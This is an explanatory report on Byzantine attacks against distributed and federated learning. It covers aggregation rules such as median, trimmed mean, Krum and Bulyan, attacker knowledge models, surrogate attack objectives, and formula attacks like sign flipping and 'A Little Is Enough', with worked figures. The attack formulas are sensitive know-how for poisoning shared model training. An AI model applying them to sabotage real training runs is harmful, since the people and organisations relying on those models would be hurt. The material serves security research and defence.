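# Optimisation-based Byzantine attacks on distributed and federated learning

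## Distributed training, malicious clients and robust aggregation

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. A server holds the model, which is a long list of numbers, and the other computers, called clients, each hold some data. Each client works out how the model should change to fit its data better and sends this update to the server, which merges all the updates into one change to the model. In federated learning, the data stay with the people or organisations that own them, and the server receives only the updates. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) cites Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, as an early test of federated learning. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of several hospitals that want a common medical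 model without showing one another their patients' records.

A server that never sees the data cannot check the updates. Some clients may be faulty, and an attacker who wants the training to fail may control others. Computer scientists call a machine that may send anything "Byzantine", after a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. In an optimisation-based Byzantine attack, the attacker treats the choice of a false update as a mathematical problem of finding the most harmful update among those that would influence the server. The answer depends mainly on the aggregation rule, the function the server uses to combine all the updates into one.

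In this report, n is the number of clients, m is the number of malicious clients, and d is the number of model parameters, which is also the length of every update. Notation varies between papers. Many use f for the number of malicious clients, and some use m for the total number of clients.

### One round of training

The basic procedure is distributed stochastic gradient descent, and Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set it out in a form that most later work shares. At the start of round t the server sends its current parameters xₜ to all n clients. Each honest client draws a random batch of its data and computes the gradient of the loss on that batch. The gradient is a vector of d numbers that points in the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and a batch gives only an estimate of it. The client sends this estimate back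 as its update uᵢ. The server applies its aggregation rule F to everything it has received and moves the model a small distance the opposite way:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(u₁, …, uₙ)

The learning rate γₜ sets the length of the step. Rounds are synchronous, so the server waits for all clients before it moves on. If a client sends no update, the server uses a vector of zeros in its place.

Federated learning keeps this loop but shifts more of the work to the clients, because messages over a phone connection are slow and costly. Each client starts from the server's model and trains it on its own data for several passes before reporting the result. The server often invites a random subset of clients to each round. It then takes a weighted average of the results. In the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write the weights as non-negative numbers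 that add up to one.

In some systems clients send gradients, and in others they send whole models. The two are equivalent for the aggregation rules below, as Fang and colleagues note. If every client takes a single local step from the same model w with the same learning rate, client i ends up at w minus a fixed multiple of its gradient. The models are therefore the gradients shifted and rescaled in the same way, which changes neither which vectors lie close together nor which value is in the middle of each coordinate.

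### Why averaging fails

The usual aggregation rule is the plain average, and one malicious client is enough to take it over completely. Suppose the last client wants the average to come out as some vector v. It sends

uₙ = n·v − (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ₋₁)

An attacker can set the server's average of all n updates to any target value v by sending n·v minus the sum of the honest updates, which then cancel. For example, if four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for some parameter, an attacker can make the average −10 by sending −54.2.

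Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every weighted sum in which no weight is zero, since the attacker can divide by its own weight. To give the malicious client a weight of zero, the server would need to know which client that is. Averaging over a random subset of the updates does not help either in the setting that Chen and colleagues study, where the attacker also knows the outcome of the server's random draws. The exact formula requires the other clients' updates. An attacker who lacks them can send just n·v, which makes the average v plus whatever the honest clients contributed, and a large v still dominates that average.

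A server could use a very simple filter to remove a value of −54.2 among values near 1, but updates of ordinary size can also do harm. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, among 40 machines and corrupted two of them (5 per cent). These two machines computed honest gradients on wrong labels, with every digit y relabelled as 9 − y, so their updates had ordinary sizes. Under plain averaging, they reduced the accuracy of a logistic regression model from 88.0 to 76.8 per cent. With the two rules that the paper proposes in place of averaging, the model reached 87.2 and 86.9 per cent. That recovery is encouraging, but the experiment did not test the rules against an attacker who tries to get around them.

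### Median and trimmed mean

Both of those rules treat each of the d coordinates separately. For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median outputs the median of the n values that the clients sent. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes the b largest and the b smallest of those values and averages the n − 2b that remain.

Take seven honest clients and no attacker. For one parameter they send

0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 2.0

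The average is 0.9. The median is the fourth value, 0.8. A trimmed mean with b = 1 drops 0.2 and 2.0 and averages the other five to 0.82; with b = 2 it averages the middle three to 0.80. Both rules miss the honest average even without an attack, because they give little or no weight to one client's unusually large value. Yin and colleagues prove an error bound for the median with an extra term for this kind of skew, and that term shrinks as each client holds more data. Their bound for the trimmed mean has no such term, but it assumes that extreme gradients are rarer. The trimmed mean also requires the server to choose b, and a b larger than necessary discards honest information, whereas the median requires no guess about the number of malicious clients.

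With an even number of clients, the median falls between two middle values. Fang and colleagues average them. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026), which otherwise keeps the 2018 definitions, uses the lower one. Without the 2.0 in the list above, averaging gives 0.75 and taking the lower value gives 0.7.

If b is at least m, every value that survives trimming lies between two honest values, and so does the average of the survivors. To see why, consider the largest surviving value. If an honest client sent it, it is already bounded by an honest value. If a malicious client sent it, at most m − 1 other malicious values exist, but the server removed at least m values from the top. At least one of the removed values is therefore honest, and it is at least as large as the survivor. The same argument works at the bottom. The median is the limiting case in which the server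 trims almost everything.

This argument shows how many malicious clients each rule can tolerate. The trimmed mean requires m ≤ b < n/2, and the median requires n > 2m, an honest majority. It also shows the weakness of both rules, because it guarantees that the output lies within the range of honest values but not that it is close to their average.

Yin and colleagues prove that training with the median converges when the malicious share of clients is below one half by a margin that grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of clients and the amount of data each one holds. For a model with millions of parameters and a few hundred clients, this margin is larger than one half, so the theorem covers no case. Even then, the range argument still applies to each coordinate separately.

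### Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

A second family of rules compares whole updates by the distance between them. One natural rule outputs the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues show that two malicious clients can defeat it. One sends a vector so distant that it moves the mean of all the updates far from the honest group, and the other sends that mean. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server selects the second client's update.

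At the other extreme, with n clients of which m are malicious, the server could examine every group of n − m updates and average the most tightly clustered one. This is safe but far too slow. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) calculate that 57 clients, 27 of them malicious, give about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups, and that a server testing a billion groups a second would need more than five months for one aggregation.

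Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, is the compromise. For each update uᵢ the server finds the n − m − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances:

s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², over the n − m − 2 updates uⱼ nearest to uᵢ

The rule outputs the single update with the lowest score, unaltered. If two updates tie, it picks the one from the lower-numbered client. Distant vectors no longer affect the result, because they are not near neighbours of any other update. The rule requires n > 2m + 2. Its computation grows with the square of n, because the server compares every pair of updates, but only linearly with d.

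For the seven values with m = 2, each value's score is the sum of its squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. Krum outputs 0.7, whose neighbours 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 give it a score of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09. The honest average is 0.9, so Krum's error is larger than the median's.

Krum may well select a malicious update, and the proof of its resilience allows for this. If it does, that update's score is no higher than any honest update's, and an honest update's neighbours are never further away than the most distant honest update. Blanchard and colleagues use these two facts to bound the distance between the selected update and the true gradient by distances among honest updates. This limits the damage a selected malicious update can do, though the limit is looser the more the honest clients differ.

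A rule that keeps one update and discards n − 1 also gives up the main benefit of having many clients, which is that their random errors average out. Multi-Krum keeps q updates and averages them. In the original version, the server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the winner each time, until it has q winners; this requires n − q > 2m + 2. A faster version scores all the updates once and averages the q with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues left the resilience of the faster version as an open question. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this version for q from 1 to n − m. For the seven values, with m = 2 and q = 5, the faster version drops 0.2 and 2.0 and outputs 0.82.

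Bareilles and colleagues find that practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and they bound Multi-Krum's error whenever n > 2m, a condition that every rule needs. They present this as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but earlier proofs exist. Blanchard and colleagues sketched one for repeated selection when n is large, and other researchers later proved that the single-scoring version is resilient. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) also gives a bound for a slight variant that tolerates any m below n/2.

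Their definition of the score also counts n − m − 1 neighbours, one more than the original n − m − 2. On the seven values, this changes Krum's output from 0.7 to 0.8. Two papers that both report results for Krum may therefore have used slightly different rules.

In high dimensions, an update can be close to the honest ones in overall distance and still be badly wrong in a single coordinate. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan, a two-step aggregation rule, to address this problem.

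1. The server runs Krum, or another resilient rule, again and again, each time moving the winner into a selection, until the selection holds n − 2m updates.
2. In each coordinate it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4m values closest to that median.

The condition is n ≥ 4m + 3, so fewer than a quarter of the clients may be malicious. It ensures that the selection contains at least 2m + 3 updates, at most m of them malicious, so the median in each coordinate again lies between honest values.

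Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, describe the second step as a trimmed mean, but it is slightly different. If the selected values in a coordinate are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0, the second step averages the three values closest to the median of 0.9, which are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and gives 0.80. A trimmed mean that cuts one value from each end gives 0.97.

| Rule | What the server outputs | Condition | Largest m when n = 100 |
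|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean of all updates | No malicious client | 0 |
| Median | Middle value in each coordinate | n > 2m | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | Mean in each coordinate after removing b values at each end | m ≤ b < n/2 | 49 |
| Krum | The update closest to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours | n > 2m + 2 | 48 |
| Multi-Krum, repeated selection | Mean of q successive Krum winners | n − q > 2m + 2 | 23 if q = 50 |
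| Multi-Krum, single scoring | Mean of the q updates with the lowest scores | n > 2m and q ≤ n − m | 49 |
| Bulyan | Mean, in each coordinate, of the n − 4m selected values nearest the median | n ≥ 4m + 3 | 24 |

The last column gives the maximum number of malicious clients for which each rule's guarantee holds. This limit is a poor guide to how much damage a smaller number of malicious clients can do, and a rule with a higher limit is not necessarily better.

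### What the attacker knows and wants

In the standard model, the attacker controls only m clients, which may be real devices it has taken over or fake ones it has registered. The server is honest. Chen and colleagues regard phones as easy targets because an outsider can reprogram them, whereas hardware and monitoring protect a company's own data centre. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe their attacker as omniscient but not omnipotent: it can read every message and the state of every machine, but it can act only by submitting updates. It cannot change the server, impersonate other clients or delay their messages.

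The two most important things an attacker may or may not know are the honest clients' updates and the server's aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr define four attackers, one for each combination of knowing or not knowing these, and the researchers' labels appear in quotation marks below.

| | Knows the aggregation rule | Does not know the aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the honest clients' updates | "agr-updates", the strongest attacker | "updates-only" |
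| Sees only what its own clients would honestly have sent | "agr-only" | "agnostic", the weakest attacker |

The upper row covers full knowledge and the lower row partial knowledge. An attacker with partial knowledge first runs the honest computation on its own m clients, withholds the results, and uses them as a sample of what the other clients are probably sending. The sample is good if the clients' data are similar and m is large enough.

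Full knowledge is hard to get in practice because the attacker would have to read every client's messages or data. Fang and colleagues use it to estimate an upper bound on the threat. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr point out that the company running the server can also use it to evaluate its own aggregation rule against the strongest attacker. The rule itself is much easier to learn, since a service may publish it to win its users' trust. An attacker who does not know the rule can craft updates against a different one, and in Fang and colleagues' experiments such updates still worked to varying degrees.

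Attackers also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model useless to everyone by lowering its accuracy on all inputs. A targeted attack changes the output only on chosen inputs, so that the model's owner notices nothing. A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the chosen inputs carry a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr consider the untargeted attack the more severe threat, since it can cripple the whole model. This is debatable, because an operator is also most likely to notice that kind of damage.

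Attacks also differ in where the attacker interferes. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the false update directly. In data poisoning, it changes only the training data on its clients, and the unaltered software then computes an update from that data, as the two machines with flipped digits did in the MNIST experiment. Data poisoning is the weaker attack, because the attacker could always send the resulting update itself, whereas most vectors of d numbers are not the gradient of any dataset it could easily construct. But data poisoning requires less access, because the attacker does not have to tamper with the training software.

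In cross-silo learning, the clients are tens to hundreds of organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all take part in every round. In cross-device learning, they are phones or similar devices, possibly millions, and the server samples a small fraction of them each round. Most of the theory above assumes that m is fixed in each round, which suits cross-silo learning, but in cross-device learning m varies by chance. If one device in a hundred is malicious and the server samples a hundred devices, a round will include one malicious client on average, but more than a third of rounds will include none and about a quarter will include two or more. A server that sets b or q for the average will therefore sometimes face more malicious clients than it has allowed for.

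### The spread of honest updates

Defence is difficult because honest clients never all send the same vector. If they did, their n − m identical copies would form a majority, and the server would output the common value. Their vectors differ partly because each client computes its gradient on a random batch, and partly because clients hold different data. One hospital may treat mostly children, for example, and one phone owner may write mostly in Portuguese. Such differences in data are called heterogeneity, and the literature often calls the data non-IID, for "not independent and identically distributed". Larger batches reduce the random error, which halves when the batch is four times as large, but they don't reduce heterogeneity.

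Differences among honest clients limit how accurate any aggregation rule can be. For example, ten clients report, at most two of them malicious, and for some parameter eight send 0 and two send 1. If the two that sent 1 are attackers, the honest average is 0. If they are honest clients with unusual data, and two of the eight that sent 0 are attackers, the honest average is 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its output must be the same, and that output is wrong in at least one of them. Bareilles and colleagues therefore judge a rule by the ratio of its squared error to the variance of the honest updates, rather than by the error alone.

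Malicious updates are harder to filter out when a model has many parameters. El Mhamdi and colleagues observed in their experiments that honest gradients differ slightly on each coordinate, and that these differences add up over many coordinates. If two honest updates differ by 0.001 in each of a million coordinates, the distance between them is 1. A rule based only on distance must then also accept a malicious update at distance 1, whatever direction the attacker has chosen.

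The problem can get worse as training progresses. The true gradient shrinks towards zero as the model approaches a good solution, while the differences among clients need not shrink. Blanchard and colleagues prove their guarantee for Krum only where the gradient is large compared with the noise in the honest estimates, and they acknowledge that elsewhere malicious clients may exploit that noise to bias the server's choice. With 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, their formula requires the true gradient to be more than nine times as long as the typical error of one honest estimate. This condition is sufficient and perhaps not necessary, so Krum may still work late in training, but the proof gives little assurance that it will.

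An attacker therefore does not need values like −54.2. It can place its update among the honest ones, where the server cannot distinguish it from the update of an honest client with unusual data. The honest clients' deviations point in many directions and partly cancel, but the attacker can choose the direction that hurts the model most, give all m of its clients the same deviation in that direction, and repeat this in the next round.

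## The attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker who wants their update to lie among the honest ones still has to choose which vector to send. The most harmful vector is the solution to an optimisation problem that is easy to write down, but no known method solves it for a model of realistic size.

### The full problem

Suppose training lasts T rounds and L(x) is the loss of model x on honest data. The attacker controls m clients and chooses what each of them sends in every round:

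maximise L(x_T) over the malicious updates u₁ᵗ, …, u_mᵗ for t = 0, …, T − 1

The server aggregates the updates and moves the model as before, and the honest clients compute their updates from the current model, which any earlier malicious updates have influenced. If m malicious clients each send d numbers per round for T rounds, the attacker has m × d × T numbers to choose, or 20 billion with 20 malicious clients, a million parameters and 1,000 rounds.

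Even 20 billion numbers understates the size of the problem, because honest clients draw their batches at random, and an attacker who fixed every number in advance would do worse than one who reacted to the model in each round. *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) therefore treats the attack as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a series of decisions with partly random outcomes. The state is the current model together with the set of malicious clients that the server has picked for the round. The action is one vector of d numbers for each of those clients, and the reward is the rise in loss between this step and the attacker's next one. These rises add up to the final loss minus the initial loss, so an attacker who maximises the expected total reward also maximises the expected final loss. The solution is a policy, a function that gives the updates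 to send in each state.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, also formulate a problem over all rounds, but without using the loss. They assign each parameter a random plus or minus sign and maximise the total distance the model moves in the direction of those signs. They reason that a model pushed far enough in a random direction does little better than guessing. This version has just as many variables, but the attacker needs no honest data to define the objective.

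### Why it is hard

Optimising over twenty billion variables can be feasible, since companies train language models with more parameters than that. They can do this because a single calculation gives the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter at once, but the attacker has no comparable shortcut.

An attacker cannot calculate exactly how an update will affect the final model, because the effect passes through all later training. In a run of 1,000 rounds, an update sent in round 5 changes the model on which every honest client computes its update in round 6, and those updates change the model in round 7. To measure the final effect, the attacker would have to run the remaining 995 rounds, but, as Xie, Fang and Gong point out, the later updates do not exist yet.

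The attacker's problem is hard even when it is small and the attacker knows everything. *Security of Distributed Gradient Descent Against Byzantine Agents* (Anand and Bastianello, 2025) gives an example with ten machines that each have a quadratic loss and exchange a single parameter without a server. One machine is malicious and the run lasts 30 steps, so the attacker chooses 30 numbers. It must also keep the parameter at one monitored machine from changing too quickly. The problem is still non-convex, so a search that only accepts improvements may stop at a solution that is not the best. Anand and Bastianello compute upper and lower bounds on the worst damage instead of its exact value.

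The aggregation rule causes another difficulty. Krum selects one update, so its output can jump when an input changes slightly. For example, suppose four malicious clients all send the same number alongside the seven honest values used earlier, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0. With n = 11 and m = 4, Krum's condition n > 2m + 2 holds, and each score counts the five nearest neighbours.

| All four malicious clients send | Krum outputs |
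|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| −0.15 | −0.15 |
| −0.20 | 0.7 |

The honest average is 0.9, so at −0.15 the attacker has reversed the sign of the server's output. At −0.20 the malicious updates score 0.65, and the server outputs the honest value 0.7 because its score is lower, at 0.59, so the attack fails. Small changes around −0.20 leave the output at 0.7, so the slope there is zero and gives the attacker no indication that −0.15 works. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr give this lack of usable slopes as their reason for not using gradient descent.

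Many attackers also cannot see the honest updates. In Li and colleagues' formulation, both the next state and the reward depend on the honest clients' data, so an attacker without those data cannot calculate how good a policy is. It could learn by trial and error, but that takes many trials, and the attacker has only the one training run it is trying to spoil.

### What attackers maximise instead

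Most published attacks replace the final loss with a surrogate objective that the attacker can measure or estimate within one round. Let g be the average of the honest gradients and a be the server's output under attack.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr maximise the distance ‖g − a‖. This objective ignores direction, so an output that overshoots in the right direction counts as much as one that is off by the same distance in a wrong direction.

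Fang and colleagues take direction into account. Let w be the new model that the server would have computed without the attack, and w′ the one it computes under attack. The vector s holds +1 for each parameter that would have increased without the attack and −1 for each that would have decreased. The attacker maximises sᵀ(w − w′), which Fang and colleagues call the directed deviation. It adds up how far the attack has pushed each parameter against the direction it would have moved. Every parameter has the same weight per unit of movement, whether its honest gradient is large or almost zero.

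Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, use the inner product g·a, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. For a small learning rate γ, one step changes the loss by about −γ(g·a), so training makes progress when the inner product is positive, and the attacker tries to make it negative. They argue that earlier guarantees, which only limit the distance between a and g, are insufficient. Near the end of training g is very short, so even a small distance can be enough to make the inner product negative. In their example, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with an average of 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median, −0.1, is within the honest range and only 0.2 from the honest average, but it moves the model the wrong way.

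An attacker with some data of its own can also estimate the loss after the current step. This loss is the closest of the four to the real goal, but it ignores everything after that step.

These objectives can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. Suppose the honest gradient is (1, 0), and one attack makes the server output (1, 2) while another makes it output (−0.1, 0). To compare their effects on the loss, suppose also that the parameters are currently x = 1 and y = 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The loss functions ½x² + ½y² and ½x² + 5y² both have the gradient (1, 0) and the value 0.5 at that point, but the first curves equally in both parameters, while the second curves ten times as sharply in y as in x.

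| Objective | Output (1, 2) | Output (−0.1, 0) | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from g | 2 | 1.1 | (1, 2) |
| Directed deviation, before multiplying by the learning rate | 0 | 1.1 | (−0.1, 0) |
| Inner product with g (lower is worse) | 1 | −0.1 | (−0.1, 0) |
| Loss after the step, ½x² + ½y² | 0.425 | 0.510 | (−0.1, 0) |
| Loss after the step, ½x² + 5y² | 0.605 | 0.510 | (1, 2) |
| Loss after one more, honest step, ½x² + 5y² | 0.328 | 0.413 | (−0.1, 0) |

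The directed deviation here counts only the first parameter, because the second would not have moved without the attack. The output (1, 2) keeps all the useful movement in the first parameter and adds a large step in the second. That step moves the model up the wall of the steep valley, so (1, 2) causes a higher loss after one round than (−0.1, 0) does. The next honest step then returns the model to exactly where it would have been without the attack. With (−0.1, 0), the model loses progress that the next step does not restore.

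An experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests that the disagreement matters in practice. They trained logistic regression on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and compared directed deviation with plain deviation, which sums the size of every parameter's change regardless of sign.

| Share of test images misclassified | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
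| Plain deviation | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Directed deviation | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Plain deviation did no damage against the trimmed mean and the median, probably because it pushes each parameter in whichever direction allows the bigger shift, and for many parameters training was already moving in that direction. Against Krum it did slightly better than directed deviation, perhaps because Krum adopts the malicious vector whole, so the honest updates contribute nothing in that round. So no surrogate is best against every rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr get good results from plain distance, but they first fix the direction of the attack, for example as the exact opposite of the honest average, which supplies the information that distance lacks.

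### From 20 billion variables to one

With a surrogate objective, attackers don't need to simulate later rounds, but the search space is still large. They shrink it with further restrictions, usually in the order below.

| Restriction added | Numbers left to choose | What the attacker gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 billion | Nothing |
| One round at a time | 20 million in each round | Plans in which one round prepares the next |
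| Identical malicious updates | 1 million | Different roles for different clients |
| Fixed direction | 1 | Every update that is not on one line |
| Estimated statistics | 1 | Accuracy, if its own clients are not typical |

Over 1,000 rounds, an attacker who works one round at a time solves 1,000 separate problems, each starting from a model the attacker already knows. Li and colleagues call such attacks myopic. Their effects on the model in different rounds may partly cancel out, which multi-round attacks are designed to prevent.

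Making the malicious updates identical often weakens the attack only slightly. Under plain averaging it doesn't weaken the attack at all, because only the sum of the malicious updates affects the result. Against Krum it helps the attacker, because the copies are neighbours at distance zero from each other. This is why three of the five distances in each malicious score were zero in the example with four malicious clients. Fang and colleagues first solve for identical updates and then add small random differences.

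But restricting malicious clients to identical updates sometimes rules out the best attack. For example, the two-client attack that Blanchard and colleagues describe against the rule that picks the vector with the smallest total squared distance to the others needs two different vectors.

Fixing the direction is by far the most drastic step. The attacker chooses a base point b, such as the honest average, and a perturbation direction p, and every malicious client sends

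u = b + λp

The scaling factor λ is then the only unknown, and the attacker can find a good value by trying several. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) shows how much depends on this value, using an attack in which every malicious client sends −ε times the honest average. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the plain average of all updates is (80 − 20ε)/100 of the honest average. An ε of 0.5 leaves 70 per cent of the honest average, so training is slower but still goes the right way. Only an ε above 4 reverses the direction. A larger λ is not always more harmful, because a robust rule may counter the larger value, as Krum did at −0.20.

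Fixing the direction p restricts the search to one line in a space of a million dimensions, and nobody knows how much more damaging the best update off that line would be. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr leave the search for the best direction to future work.

An attacker with partial knowledge must also estimate the honest average, its signs or its spread from its own clients' data. The problem still has one variable, but its objective is less accurate. In the logistic regression experiment by Fang and colleagues, having only partial knowledge made little difference against Krum, lowering the error rate from 0.80 to 0.72. Against the trimmed mean, it lowered the error rate from 0.52 to 0.23, so the attacker with partial knowledge added about a quarter as many errors as the one with full knowledge.

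Attackers can also shrink the problem by compressing the vectors, which for large networks would otherwise take too much memory and training time. Li and colleagues do this while still considering many rounds.

### What a failed attack proves

Every update that a restricted attack can produce is also allowed in the full problem, so a restricted attack cannot cause a higher final loss than the worst possible attack. The final loss measured in an experiment is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. This is true even if the attacker maximised a poor surrogate, because the comparison uses only the final loss.

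An attack that ruins the model proves that the aggregation rule is vulnerable in that setting, but a failed attack does not prove that the rule is secure, because a better attack may exist among the updates that the search left out.

A weak attack can make an aggregation rule look much safer than it is. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested attacks on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes, using 80 clients, a fifth of them malicious. The attacker knew the aggregation rule and saw all the honest updates. Against the median, an earlier attack by Fang and colleagues lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own attack lowered it by 11.0 points with the same knowledge. Against the trimmed mean, the earlier attack lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and the new one by 23.4. Even the larger figures are only lower bounds on the damage an attacker could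 do.

For the same reason, the "upper bound" that Fang and colleagues estimate by giving their attacker full knowledge shows only how much their own attack gains from more information. Other attacks might do more damage with the same information.

A true upper bound requires a proof that covers every possible malicious update. *Secure Distributed Optimization Under Gradient Attacks* (Yu and Kar, 2022) gives such a proof for machines that exchange models without a server. An attacker can replace the gradients of some machines with anything, but those machines otherwise follow the procedure. The method still converges to the exact solution if the attacked share is below 1/(1 + κ), where κ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. For the loss ½x² + 5y², κ is 10, so the guarantee holds if fewer than one machine in eleven is attacked. The proof also requires convex losses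 with a common minimum, and the losses of deep neural networks are generally not convex.

The worst case lies somewhere between the damage done by the strongest known attack and the best proven upper bound, and either can be far from it. The evidence is best when the two match. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) shows such a match for stability, which measures how much a trained model can change when someone replaces a single training example. The paper proves an upper bound that holds for any malicious behaviour, then constructs a case that matches it when at least a third but fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

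## Attacks computed from the mean and spread of honest updates

The attacks that need the least computation use a formula instead of a search. The attacker measures or estimates the average of the honest updates, and sometimes their spread, puts these into the formula and sends the result from every malicious client. Researchers still use such attacks as standard tests. For example, *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) includes two of them, sign flipping and A Little Is Enough, with 8 malicious clients out of 20.

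As before, g is the average of the honest updates. The standard deviation of the honest values for parameter j is σⱼ. The typical distance of an honest update from g is σ, so σ² is the sum of the σⱼ².

### Random noise and sign flipping

An attacker who knows nothing can send random numbers. A vector of d independent random numbers with standard deviation τ has a length of about τ√d, so with a million parameters even τ = 0.1 gives a length of 100. Krum ignores such a vector because it has no near neighbours, not even among the other noise vectors. The median hardly moves either, because ten noisy clients add about five high and five low values for each parameter. Noise weak enough to get past these defences has no consistent direction, so its effects mostly cancel over many rounds.

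Sign flipping pushes the aggregated update against the honest gradient. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, define it as each malicious client computing its own gradient and sending the negative. With 20 per cent malicious clients, the attack only slows training. It shrinks the plain average to about 60 per cent of its honest value, and shrinks the median by about as much for parameters whose gradient is small compared with its spread.

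Krum usually rejects flipped updates because they get higher scores than honest ones. On average, the squared distance between two honest updates is 2σ², because each carries its own random error. It is also 2σ² between two flipped updates, but 2σ² + 4‖g‖² between an honest update and a flipped one. An honest client has enough honest peers to fill its list of n − m − 2 neighbours. A flipped one has only m − 1 flipped peers, so it must fill the rest of its list with honest updates at the larger distance. This protection fades late in training, when ‖g‖ is close to zero and 4‖g‖² is small compared with the random variation in the distances.

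Flipped updates also lie far apart from one another because each keeps its own random error. Both attacks below avoid this by having all the malicious clients send the same vector.

### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, assume that the honest values for each parameter follow a normal distribution with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ. Every malicious client sends

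uⱼ = μⱼ + zσⱼ

for every parameter j, with the same z throughout. The attacker wants z to be as large as possible while uⱼ still becomes the median.

That requires a majority of the clients at uⱼ or beyond. A majority of n clients is n/2 + 1, rounded down, and the attacker supplies m of them. So s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m honest clients must happen to send values even farther out than uⱼ. If n − m clients are honest, a share s/(n − m) of them must lie beyond z standard deviations, which gives

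Φ(z) = (n − m − s)/(n − m)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean.

Baruch and colleagues work through an example with 24 malicious clients among 50. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest clients to be farther from the mean than the malicious value uⱼ. Their first version divides by all 50 clients and gets Φ(z) = 48/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75. The correct fraction is 24/26 = 0.923, which gives z of about 1.43, because the malicious clients all submit uⱼ and only the 26 honest clients can be farther out.

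| | Dividing by all 50 clients | Dividing by the 26 honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| Honest clients expected beyond uⱼ | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Chance that at least two lie beyond it | 28% | 60% |

Baruch and colleagues expected enough outliers "with high probability", but at z = 1.75 the attacker has too few for most parameters. They probably corrected the formula before NeurIPS published the paper in 2019. In the reviews the conference put online, one reviewer writes the submission's condition with (n − m − s)/(n − m), the fraction over honest clients only.

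The limit on z is unnecessary against the plain median. If the 24 malicious clients sent an enormous value instead, the median would be the average of the two largest honest values, which average about 1.8 standard deviations above the honest mean. The limit matters against rules that discard values far from the centre, such as Bulyan's second step.

The value of z also matters for Krum. The squared distance from the malicious vector to an honest update averages (1 + z²)σ². At z = 1 this is 2σ², the same as the average squared distance between two honest updates. The malicious vector also has m − 1 copies of itself at distance zero, so on average it gets the lowest Krum score.

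A shift of one standard deviation is small compared with the differences between clients, but the attack repeats it in the same direction every round. Suppose one parameter x has the loss ½cx², so its honest gradient is cx, and the server's output is cx + zσⱼ. Training then settles where this output is zero, at x = −zσⱼ/c instead of 0. More rounds or a lower learning rate do not correct this error, which is larger when the loss is flatter. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes the attack as perturbations that are hard to distinguish from the honest variance and accumulate over time. It proposes momentum as a defence, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients so that honest updates differ less.

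Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 clients on two image tasks. They trained a network with almost 80,000 parameters on MNIST and a convolutional network with about a million on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. To learn how large a shift does harm, they first had every client shift its values while the server took a plain average.

| Shift in standard deviations | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
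|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy | 96.1% | 89.0% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 59.6% | 28.4% | 20.9% | 17.5% |

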